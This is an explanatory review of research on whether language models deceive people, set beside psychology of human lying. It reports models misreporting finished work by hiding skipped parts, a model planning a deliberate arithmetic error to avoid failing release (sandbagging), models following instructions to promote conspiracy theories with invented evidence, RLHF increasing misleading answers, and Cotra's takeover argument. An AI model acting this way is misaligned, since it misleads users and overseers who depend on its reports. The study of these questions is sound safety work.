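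The original authors defend their design as realistic. They argue that human evaluators cannot read a long article for every answer they rate, and that widely used training software often shortens its inputs. Chandna and colleagues reply that a developer would treat both choices as serious bugs, and that the paper never mentions them. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but few readers would have noticed what that implied. The evaluators in the study also had the passage on their screens, so the reward model had less information than they did.

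The reanalysis does not dispute that evaluators, working under blind conditions and with money at stake, accepted far more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one. But the reading experiments no longer show that a competently run RLHF process would produce such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. They consider the risk plausible for future models but doubt the size of the effect that the study reported.

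### What an explanation adds to a false verdict

Researchers who tell a model to mislead people avoid these problems because they know where the falsehood came from. They can also vary one feature of the falsehood at a time.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a false verdict from the effect of the explanation that came with it. 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, which the researchers had given either "This is false because..." or "This is true because..." to complete.

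| | False headline, which the AI called true | True headline, which the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict alone | +0.71 points | −1.72 points |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 points | −0.72 points |

The AI's false verdict accounted for most of the effect on people's beliefs, and adding an explanation increased the effect by almost half. When the AI called a false headline true, explanations that did not logically support that verdict left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, which is about as much as an explanation added on average. When the AI called a true headline false, the researchers found no reliable evidence that invalid explanations misled people less.

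Careful thinking did not clearly protect people from deceptive explanations, since those who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 points more than honest ones did. This may partly be because honest feedback often agrees with what people already think, which gives them less reason to change their ratings. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They also had the model write five deceptive explanations for each headline and kept a highly ranked one, so the experiment shows more about the effect of selected falsehoods than about GPT-3's typical output.

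The verdict alone had much less effect in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, where 420 students began, on average, 95% sure of the right answer to the final question. A message that only stated the supposed correct answer changed 17% of students' minds, and a conversation changed 42%. Students who were already sure of their answer to a reasoning question had grounds to ignore an unsupported claim, whereas someone judging an unfamiliar headline has little reason to doubt the AI's verdict.

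### Models compared with human persuaders

If people are simply easy to mislead, a person might mislead them as well as a model does. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Its first study had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and could earn money for correct answers. The other 354 were persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. A control group of 180 quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice "may or may not be helpful".

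| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers, and human persuaders lowered it by about 8. Quiz takers resisted Claude's attempts to mislead them more often than not, choosing its wrong answer about 46% of the time. Claude's persuasion doesn't account for all of those errors, because people in the control group, who worked alone, chose a wrong answer about 30% of the time.

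In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, deceptive arguments lowered people's accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. On the types of question that both studies used, people chose the wrong answer 34.7% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it and 28.2% of the time when human persuaders did, though the human figure came from the earlier study. DeepSeek had no significant advantage over human persuaders when arguing for right answers.

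Claude's advantage over the human persuaders may come partly from style. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the humans wrote 14. Claude also used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these tended to succeed more often. Word counts can't establish that these words caused the difference, and DeepSeek used them more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people.

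Jones and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in their fourth experiment, where participants relied on an AI adviser 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. They also cite work by Benton and colleagues (2024) in which an AI assistant misled people making a simulated business decision.

### Whether people catch on

People became warier of Claude over the ten questions of Liu and colleagues' quiz. Claude began about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. The decline was steeper when it argued for wrong answers and not significant when it argued for right ones. The human persuaders' success did not change. Some quiz takers seem to have noticed Claude misleading them, since they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. Afterwards they agreed with Claude 60.5%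 of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Noticing a human persuader doing the same made no significant difference.

People therefore learned something, but mainly from questions they already knew the answer to. Jones and colleagues show that this can help very little when a person is unsure of the answer. In their second experiment, which gave students no feedback, GPT-4.5 persuaded them on the last question 89% of the time after arguing for four wrong answers, and 90% of the time after arguing for four right ones. In their first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation, but a model that had argued for four wrong answers still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

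At the end of the first experiment, students rated, on seven-point scales, how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest mistakes and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Those who had talked to the consistently wrong model gave average ratings of 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for deliberate deception. They had seen the correct answers, so they knew the adviser was often wrong, but they could not tell why. The researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answers, though it was capable of giving the right ones.

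### Recent models, misleading truths and corrections

The models in most of these experiments are now old. The last of Costello and colleagues' studies on conspiracy theories, with 1,272 participants, included four newer ones. The researchers left the models' normal safeguards in place, but told them to argue for or against a theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (100-point scale) | Share of its checked claims that were false |
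|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to make people more convinced of the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so people became less convinced. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this instruction, though the other three models followed it in at least 88% of conversations.

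Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini, though its share of false claims was about half theirs. In each of the first two studies in the series, belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. A model can raise belief with accurate claims by paltering, for example by putting two true facts side by side to suggest a connection that does not exist.

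Corrections worked well. After the first study, participants had a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims, and their average belief fell to about six points below where it had started. One participant in the second study was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, then 99% confident after the misleading conversation and 10% confident after the correction. But the researchers knew which participants the model had misled and could follow up at once, whereas an ordinary user gets no correction unless somebody notices the problem.

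### Errors that nobody asked for

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave people ordinary answers from Step 3.5 Flash, including its mistakes, whereas in the experiments with instructed models the researchers chose which answer or conclusion the model would defend. One of its studies analysed responses from 310 Americans, who answered six questions and could decline any of them. Half could consult the AI. Overall, the paper found that access to advice made people less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. A wrong answer can therefore do harm even when it doesn't overturn a correct belief, because some people would otherwise have admitted that they did not know.

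Liang and colleagues found a second example of RLHF increasing misleading language without an instruction to mislead. After they trained a shopping assistant, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. Paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims also became more common. This supports the general idea behind Wen and colleagues' study and does not depend on their code. However, the experiment measured satisfaction, not whether someone looking for errors would have caught them.

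### Misleading reports of finished work

By 2026 people were giving models whole projects and then reading the models' own accounts of the results. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience of this, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both since superseded. On long or difficult tasks, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. Their reports listed many completed steps, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down what was missing. In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the experiments from a published paper and try some variations, and it often skipped substantial parts without saying so.

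The missing parts tended to be the difficult ones, where failure would have been most obvious. When a report did mention a gap, it might list it under "limitations" without making clear that the model had skipped that part of the task. The researcher repeatedly believed that a project was going well, then found out that it was not. Other AI models that reviewed the work were sometimes misled too, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for.

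These reports are hard to classify as lies or hallucinations. When the researcher asked, "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically replied at once that it had not, so the correct answer was in some sense available to it, which makes the original report look more like a lie. But a direct question may prompt a model to check its work for the first time. The researcher had not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and suspects they have learned to make their work look successful, possibly because training rewarded this on tasks that are hard to check.

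The article gives no error rates, and its author notes that their use of models is unusual, with very hard tasks and little supervision. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming should see less of this. The author also gave a 70% chance that this exact problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected it to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like. Still, the observations add a case that the experiments lack, in which the evaluator was an expert who had set the task, had far more than three minutes, and was still misled.

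### Instructed, unintended and strategic falsehood

The studies differ in where the falsehood came from and whether the model had the correct answer, and readers need to know both to decide whether a study shows lying.

| Study | Source of the falsehood | Did the model have the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Instruction | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Instruction | Not tested |
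| Jones and colleagues | Instruction | Yes, according to the researchers |
| Costello and colleagues | Instruction | To a large extent: GPT-4o made far fewer false claims when told to be truthful |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Training | Usually not, because most of the story was missing |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Training | Not tested |
| Redwood Research | Probably training | Apparently, since the model admitted the gap when asked |

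Experiments in which researchers instruct a model to give false answers are best suited to measuring how people respond to those answers. The researchers know the correct answers, randomly assign who receives the false ones, and use a control group to estimate what people would have believed otherwise. The results show that a model can mislead a substantial minority of people on questions they could have answered alone, and most people on questions where they are unsure. These experiments cannot show how often a model would mislead people without being instructed to.

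Comparing a model before and after training can show that its falsehoods became more convincing without anyone asking for this. But the comparison depends on realistic training, which the reading experiments had trouble achieving. It also doesn't show whether the false answers were lies or mistakes.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity on the model that had been through RLHF, and it did little better than chance. A similar detector, built by other researchers, had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods which catch deliberately planted deception may fail on the kind that emerges by accident. There may also have been nothing to detect, if the model's internal activity didn't represent its programs as faulty.

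Strategic falsehood is the hardest to demonstrate, partly because researchers define it differently. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, call deception strategic if the system can produce true answers but gives false ones selectively, depending on its rewards, incentives or instructions. A model that follows an instruction to mislead meets this definition, even though the plan came from the person who wrote the instruction. A developer who worries about being deceived is concerned instead with a model that produces falsehoods without being told to.

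To show that, an experiment would have to leave out the instruction, establish separately that the model had the correct answer, and vary what the model stood to gain from a false one. People would then have to judge the answers without knowing which were false. None of these studies did all of this. The misleading work reports come closest, but they are based on one person's experience, and no one varied the incentives to see whether the reports changed.

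## How well people lie and how well they catch lies

Psychologists were measuring how often people catch each other's lies long before language models existed. Their findings bear on a common remark, that humans are not very good at lying, which can mean at least four things:

- Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth.
- Most people dislike lying and seldom do it.
- Listeners usually notice a lie when they hear one.
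- A deception that has to last for months tends to come apart.

A person could hate lying, find it tiring and still fool everyone, so each claim needs its own evidence. The evidence clearly contradicts only the claim that listeners usually notice lies.

### The effort of lying

A liar has to recall the truth, hold it back, invent something that fits what the listener already knows, and remember the lie afterwards. If this is extra work, lying should take longer than telling the truth. In one common test, people answer yes-or-no questions as fast as they can, truthfully when the question appears in one colour and falsely when it appears in another. Everyone answers the same questions both ways, so differences between the questions cannot explain a difference in speed.

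In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues combined 114 studies that used this test or one of three similar ones, with 3,307 participants. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer than true answers on average. After a correction for unpublished studies, the difference was 1.05 on Cohen's *d*, a scale on which psychologists count anything above 0.8 as a large effect. No study found that lies were significantly faster. In a related experiment, people pointed a Nintendo Wii remote at the answer they wanted to give, and when they lied, their arms first drifted towards the true answer.

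A delay of a ninth of a second is of very little use to a listener. Two earlier reviews of how quickly people answered in interviews found differences of only 0.02 and 0.13, neither of them significant. The interviewers often used stopwatches and timed only a few answers, so they may have missed a real delay, but a listener in an ordinary conversation doesn't even have a stopwatch. The delay is also easy to hide. In 17 studies where researchers told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down their truthful answers, the difference fell to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

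In most of these tests the experimenter also decides when people lie, so the tests leave out the decision to lie. When lying earns money, people lie more if they are tired or short of time, so deciding to lie may be easy even if carrying out the lie is not. Some everyday lies also need little invention. For example, "I love it" is a stock reply to an unwanted present and probably takes less thought than a tactful honest answer.

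### How often people lie

Economists long assumed that people would lie about private information whenever it paid. A simple test is to have people roll a die in private and report the number, paying them more for higher numbers. No one can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this general kind and found that people lie "surprisingly little". On average, they took only about a quarter of the extra money they could have made by lying. If a die roll paid a dollar a point, honest people would average $3.50, people who always reported a six would get $6, and the people in these studies would average about $4.10. The researchers' follow-up experiments suggested two main motives, which are wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest. The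 second can make someone hesitate to report a six even when they rolled a six.

Surveys suggest that people differ greatly in how often they lie. Serota (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent reported none, and 5% accounted for almost half of the lies. One day's answers cannot show whether someone lies habitually or was just having a bad day, so Serota and two colleagues later had more than 630 people record their lies for three months. According to UAB News (2021), they recorded 116,336 lies, or about two per person per day. Roughly three-quarters of the participants told at most two a day. About 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% told more than 15, "day in day out".

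These surveys depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. People also tend to see their own half-truths as tact or exaggeration, so they may leave many of them out. The die-rolling studies avoid this problem, but they usually involve small sums and no victim the liar knows. The two kinds of evidence agree well enough to support the claim that most people lie sparingly, though people who seldom lie may still do it very well.

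### How often listeners notice

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines 206 studies in which 24,483 people, without training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. In most of the studies, half the statements were lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges got about 54% right. They believed 61% of the true statements but recognised only 47% of the lies.

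The average is hard to improve on. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other professionals did no better than ordinary people who judged the same statements. People who read a transcript did about as well as those who could also hear or see the speaker, so having only the text is not much of a disadvantage. People who watched silent video did worst, at 50.5%. Some studies reported accuracy of about 70%, but they used few statements, and Bond and DePaulo attributed the high scores to chance.

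Some circumstances affected whether speakers looked honest without making lies much easier to spot. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest on video, apparently whether or not they were lying. Observers of silent video believed 54% of speakers who had little reason to care whether they were believed and 47% of those who had more. Bond and DePaulo think this is because people imagine liars as anxious and tormented, and honest people who fear they won't be believed look much the same. People found planned lies somewhat harder to detect than unplanned ones.

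The evidence does not clearly support the idea that some people are naturally good liars. Earlier research had suggested that people differ more in how well they lie than in how well they detect lies. *Disentangling Person and Message Effects on Variation in Lie-Detection Judgments* tested this with more than 45,000 judgements, using several statements from each speaker. It found that some statements were easier to judge than others, but that speakers did not reliably differ in how easy they were to judge.

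Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) are more optimistic about lie detection. They argue that indirect measures reveal some unconscious ability to tell lies from truths, and that people may hesitate to call a statement a lie because a false accusation can damage the accuser's reputation. Even if they are right, a listener who unconsciously reacts to a lie but still believes it has been fooled. Bond and DePaulo point out that the gap between 54% accuracy and chance is larger than most effects in social psychology when measured against how much judges differ from one another. Even so, people's ability is far too weak to rely on when judging a single statement.

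Every lie that a judge accepts is a success for the liar. If people lied badly enough for others to notice, the judges would score much higher than 54%. The judges also knew that some of the statements were lies, whereas liars in everyday life seldom face an audience that has been asked to look for them. A single lie usually works, even if people are poor liars in the sense that lying takes effort and troubles their conscience.

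The lies in these studies were easy ones, because the speakers usually told them once, to strangers who could not check them and would never meet the speakers again.

### Why so little shows

Listeners might miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. People across the world say that liars avoid eye contact and fidget. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues combined 120 studies of 158 possible *cues to deception*, features of speech or behaviour that might differ between lies and truths. Nearly three-quarters of the cues had no connection with lying, and most of the others had only a weak one.

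Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the behaviour that makes people suspect a lie with the behaviour that goes with lying. Eye contact had little effect on people's judgements, despite what they say about it. They were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). The cues that influenced people overlapped considerably with the genuine ones, so Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. People fail mainly because the genuine cues are weak, so telling them what to look for should help only a little.

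The amount of detail in an account is one of the better cues to whether it is true. In *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) report that truthful accounts typically contain more details than invented ones, with an effect size of 0.55. Someone who judged by detail alone would get about 61% right if half the accounts were lies. But investigators often tell the researchers that they cannot use this cue in practice, because some people talk more than others and a liar who knows about the cue can add details.

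*Truth bias* is the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains it with *truth-default theory*, which holds that people normally believe a statement without considering whether it is honest, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. This leaves them open to deception, but it works well when most people are honest.

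A calculation with Bond and DePaulo's figures shows how well people catch lies. Suppose someone hears 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, and judges them as accurately as people do in experiments.

| | Believes | Suspects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 549 | 351 | 900 |
| Lies | 53 | 47 | 100 |

This person is right 596 times. Someone who believed everything would be right 900 times. Of the 398 statements that arouse suspicion, only 47 are lies, so about seven accusations in eight would be false. (A real person would probably become less suspicious if lies were this rare.)

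*How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) presents Levine's explanation alongside a different one from the psychologist Chris Street. Street argues that people make a sensible guess rather than believing automatically. When they have no evidence about a particular statement, they rely on their general knowledge that most people tell the truth. In an experiment by Street and colleagues, people relied more on this general knowledge as the specific clues became less informative, as his account predicts.

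The two theories differ over what might help. If people believe by default, something has to make them consider that a statement could be a lie, whereas if they are guessing, they mainly need better evidence. Suspicion alone does not seem to be enough. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, judges who caught more lies also tended to believe fewer true statements (a correlation of −0.53), so they were more suspicious but not much better at telling lies from truths.

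### What liars think others can see

Liars often overestimate how obvious their lies are. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec showed this in *The Illusion of Transparency* (1998) with a game in which one player in each round secretly lied. The liars expected about half of the other players to identify them, but only about a quarter did. A liar can feel their own racing heart and finds it hard to imagine how little of this other people notice. The remark that humans are bad at lying may sound so plausible partly because people judge it by how their own lies feel.

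People can avoid the nerves and effort of lying by believing the falsehood themselves. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A job applicant who sincerely overrates his ability has nothing to hide and no second version of events to remember. If the employer later finds out, the applicant can truthfully say he was mistaken, and may be punished less. People can form such beliefs in ordinary ways, for instance by stopping their search for information once they find something they like. The applicant is not lying, because he believes his claim, but he may still mislead the employer and gain from it.

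If listeners can barely detect conscious lies, as the 54% figure suggests, liars gain little from hiding the signs. Von Hippel and Trivers reply to this objection that experiments underestimate real detection, because they use strangers who have little at stake and cannot ask questions. This is a fair criticism of many experiments, but Bond and DePaulo also looked at high-stakes lies and at judgements by long-term acquaintances, and accuracy stayed within a few points of 50%.

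Robert Kurzban made a more basic objection in *Two Problems with "Self-Deception": No "Self" and No "Deception"*, a commentary published with the paper. He argued that the mind consists of many specialised parts that need not share information, so a person can hold a flattering belief in one part and contrary information in another without any deception. Self-deception also has a drawback, because people act on their beliefs. An applicant who convinces both himself and the employer that he is qualified may take a job he cannot do.

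Some experimental evidence supports the theory. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele told some participants that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on an intelligence test. These participants became more confident about their results, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. But people can inflate their opinion of their intelligence more easily than they can forget where they were last night, so the theory may apply much better to some falsehoods than to others.

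### Programs that classify human lies

If each cue is weak, a computer might do better by combining many of them. Researchers train a program on statements labelled true or deceptive so that it learns which word patterns go with each label, then test it on other statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this work on human lies and found an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 classifiers, where guessing would give 50%.

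This is far better than the 54% that people manage without help. But trained people who score statements by hand, for example for sensory detail, reach about 70%. Because such different approaches reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 70 to 75%. More advanced technology has made little difference. When researchers trained them for the task, classifiers built on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical ones. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, did about one point worse than the simple classifiers. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review does not cover the newest models.

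The 74.4% figure may be too high. Accuracy dropped by almost five points when researchers tested a classifier on a different collection of statements from the one it was trained on, and they did this for only 24% of the classifiers. The most widely reused collection combines genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid online workers. A classifier could score well on it by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying.

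Poor labels can also lower scores. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. One popular collection, of courtroom testimony, relies largely on verdicts, so it may label an honest defendant a liar if the jury was wrong. Even a perfect lie detector would score below 100% on such a test. Results also depend heavily on the collection. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 80% of the courtroom clips and 75% of the hotel reviews, but on only 56% of the statements in which people described someone they liked or disliked. An average over such different tasks reflects the research so far more than any natural limit, and Loconte and colleagues say only that current research habits are unlikely to raise it.

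Programs also do poorly when lies are rare. If 90% of the statements belong to one class, the review predicts an average accuracy of 83.6%, which is lower than the 90% a program would score by always choosing the larger class.

Language models without special training detect lies about as well as people do. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge 700 human statements, and accuracy was 54.6%. When the models could first consult the main writings on one of seven theories of deception, accuracy was 54.5%, but the choice of theory changed how often they believed the speaker. Models judged 88% of statements true after consulting truth-default theory and 32% after consulting the "verifiability approach", the theory that honest people offer checkable details and liars avoid them. The models could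 see whether a detail was checkable but had no way to check it.

### How long deceptions come apart

Outside the laboratory, people can check what they are told. In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they had found out. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students had usually discovered the lie hours, weeks or months later. They had heard about it from someone else, found physical evidence, noticed a conflict with something they already knew, or received a confession. Sánchez and colleagues report that across four studies of this kind, 82% of the clues people mentioned came from such outside information and 17% from the liar's behaviour.

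Students may find dramatic discoveries easier to remember, and in a further study, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) did not find the same pattern. Sánchez and colleagues therefore asked people, over ten weeks, to fill in a questionnaire each time they felt they had caught a lie. People discovered many of the lies unexpectedly. When they were already suspicious, they watched the other person's behaviour and looked for outside information, and they found the outside information more useful. Nobody checked whether the reported lies were actually lies, so some may have been honest statements.

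A liar's behaviour may still matter before the lie is exposed. Novotny, Carr and colleagues argue in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* that nonverbal signs arouse suspicion, which then leads people to look for hard evidence. Masip and Sánchez (2019) re-examined the same data in *How People Really Suspect Lies* and disagreed in part. Behaviour did play a larger role in arousing suspicion than in exposing the lie, but outside information seemed to prompt both more often than behaviour did.

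A lie becomes more likely to be exposed over time because each new fact may contradict it. If a lie has a 10% chance of coming to light in any given week, and the weeks are independent, the chance that it comes to light within 20 weeks is 88%. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, which don't fit every lie. A false claim about where someone spent Saturday night may conflict with photographs, receipts and friends' memories, but a false claim about a private feeling may leave no evidence and can last a lifetime.

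All these studies also start from lies that people discovered, or believe they discovered, so they leave out any deception that nobody noticed. They show how people uncover long-running deceptions, but not what share of those deceptions goes undetected.

Experiments confirm that outside information helps. In eight experiments that Sánchez and colleagues describe, people who saw only the speaker's behaviour judged 57% of statements correctly, while those who also had background information judged 75% correctly. In another experiment, some people learned what incentive each speaker had to lie or tell the truth. Those who knew only the incentive got 97% right, so the incentives must have been a nearly perfect guide. Those who also watched the speaker got 76% right, because useless cues in the speaker's behaviour distracted them from the incentive.

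Listeners can also get new information by asking questions. Bond and DePaulo found that just talking with someone did not make people better at judging whether that person was lying, and made them more likely to believe what they heard. The questions have to be hard for a liar to answer, so interviewers can ask for the story in reverse order or raise something the liar has not prepared for. Research cited by Loconte and colleagues found 71% accuracy with interviews designed to make lying more demanding, compared with 56% with standard interviews.

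*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes an argument by Levine and colleagues that experiments have been unrealistic because the listener only watches passively for signs of lying. They had an expert interview 33 people about whether they had cheated in a quiz, and he judged every one correctly. Five other experts were right in 97.8% of another 89 interviews. These experts knew the quiz and what an honest player should be able to say about it, which an investigator may not. But when untrained students watched recordings of the two sets of interviews, they got 79% and 94% right, far above the usual 54%. The students asked no questions themselves, so the experts' questions must have drawn out answers that even an untrained observer could judge.

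## Whether a model would find lying hard because people do

If people find lying hard, perhaps a language model will too. The idea is a natural one, because models learn from human writing and often sound like people. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People find lying hard.
2. A model will find it hard as well, either because the same causes operate in the model or because the model copies people.
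3. A model will therefore lie rarely, or so badly that someone notices.

The argument that a model would find lying hard because people do works only if "hard" means the same thing throughout. Lying is hard for most people in the sense that they are reluctant to do it, and a model that shared their reluctance would rarely lie. Lying also takes people slightly more effort, but this hardly shows, since the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review recognised only 47% of lies. A model with every human weakness as a liar would still get about half its lies past a human judge. The human evidence gives reason to expect a model to lie badly only when it has to keep up a deception for a long time, because new facts can expose it.

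### Cotra's reply

A more technical version of the argument concerns *gradient descent*, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers by small amounts to improve its score. Some people expect it to find an honest model more easily than a deceptive one, because an honest model only has to state what it believes, while a deceptive one has to hold one set of beliefs and present another. As support, they note that people find elaborate lies tiring and often end up deceiving themselves.

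Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed the comparison with people in a footnote to Cold Takes' *Appendices* (2022), which accompanies a long essay on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover. "Humans find lying difficult and unnatural due to our specific evolutionary history," she writes, and training an AI would not necessarily reproduce the pressures behind this. She concedes that it plausibly would, especially since developers would be trying to reward honesty.

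Her main reply, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that she expects deception to earn significantly more reward than honesty, because the people who give the rewards have blind spots. If an honest model earned almost as much as a deceptive one, she thinks the naturalness of honesty might tip the balance, though she is far from certain. She adds that most people seldom face situations in which lying has a very high expected benefit, and that when they do, they often lie even though it is difficult, as undercover agents do when their lives depend on not getting caught.

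Police forces and spy agencies choose their agents carefully and train them, so agents may be weak evidence of how an average person would cope with lying. Developers also train models, and if that training happened to reward deception, a model would be more like an agent than an average person.

A related hope is that a model might learn that deception is wrong while it is still bad at deceiving, and keep the aversion later. Adults teach children not to steal while the children are easy to catch, and most of those children grow up to avoid theft even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts that a model would develop this way, partly because it might instead learn any attitude that happened to go with good scores early on, such as curiosity or a dislike of sameness. A model also differs from a child because it has already absorbed a huge amount of text when this training begins, possibly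 including papers about how such training works.

Her point about the wrong lesson also applies to children. A child could easily learn "don't get caught" instead of "don't steal", yet most people turn out reasonably honest. Nobody knows how much of that honesty depends on things that children have and models lack.

### The exchange over the footnote

One reader of the footnote objected that evolution is not a mechanism. Natural selection affects how hard a person finds lying only through the genes that person inherits. The difficulty itself must come from the brain those genes build and from what that brain learns during a lifetime. The useful question is therefore what happens within a lifetime to make lying hard, and whether anything similar would happen to an AI as it learns.

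The reader also pointed out that an AI might find lying hard for reasons that have no human counterpart. An AI's different history doesn't rule this out, just as leaving the sprinkler off doesn't guarantee a dry pavement, because it might rain.

In *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, Cotra answered that she should have written "evolutionary, cultural, and individual history". She had used evolution as shorthand for something many cultures share, and had not meant that people have genes against lying. She claimed only that an AI comes from a very different process than a person does, so the human case is fairly weak evidence about the AI. She agreed that research into why people find lying hard might inspire work on honest AI, but she was somewhat pessimistic about it.

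Another commenter doubted that people are honest. According to the "elephant in the brain" hypothesis, people lie all the time, but the conscious part of the mind believes the justifications it gives, so people think of themselves as honest. Someone else in the discussion said they find lying easy and natural except when they are unsure of getting away with it.

In the experiments with private die rolls, participants passed up most of the money they could safely have earned by lying, which suggests that most people are not like that last commenter. The hypothesis about hidden motives is harder to test. If a model learned to believe its own excuses, its statements would match its beliefs but still mislead people, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

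The reader was right that "evolution" explains very little by itself. Even so, people's difficulty with lying would be stronger evidence about models only if someone named the causes that make lying hard for people and showed that they also operate in a model.

### The human causes, one at a time

People have to remember their lies. A model hardly has this problem within a single conversation, because it receives the whole conversation, including its own false statements, as input each time it produces a word. Models sometimes make mistakes about earlier text, particularly in very long conversations, but they still have a full record that human liars usually lack.

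Inventing a lie and holding back the truth can still take a model extra work. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in text that users do not see. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this reasoning in o3 and o4-mini, two older OpenAI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, described the results in *Can We Stop AI Deception?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In one test, a model learned that the developer would not release it if it did too well on a task. In its reasoning, it planned to calculate each product correctly and then add them up wrongly on purpose.

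The deliberate mistake took the model only a few more words of reasoning than an honest answer would have. Someone who saw only the final answer would have taken it for an ordinary arithmetic error. Lying can be even simpler on a yes-or-no question, because the model only has to reverse the right answer.

Emotion also makes lying hard for many people, who feel guilty when they lie or afraid that someone will find out. Whether a language model has anything like feelings is an open question, but the argument holds if anything makes a model less inclined to lie, and developers can train a model to be less inclined. Apollo and OpenAI used a page or so of principles, such as never deceiving anyone and stopping to report a conflict between goals. OpenAI then trained o3 to reason about these principles before acting, using examples of only one kind of misbehaviour, secretly breaking a rule. The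 researchers tested the trained model in 26 scenarios that covered about seven other kinds.

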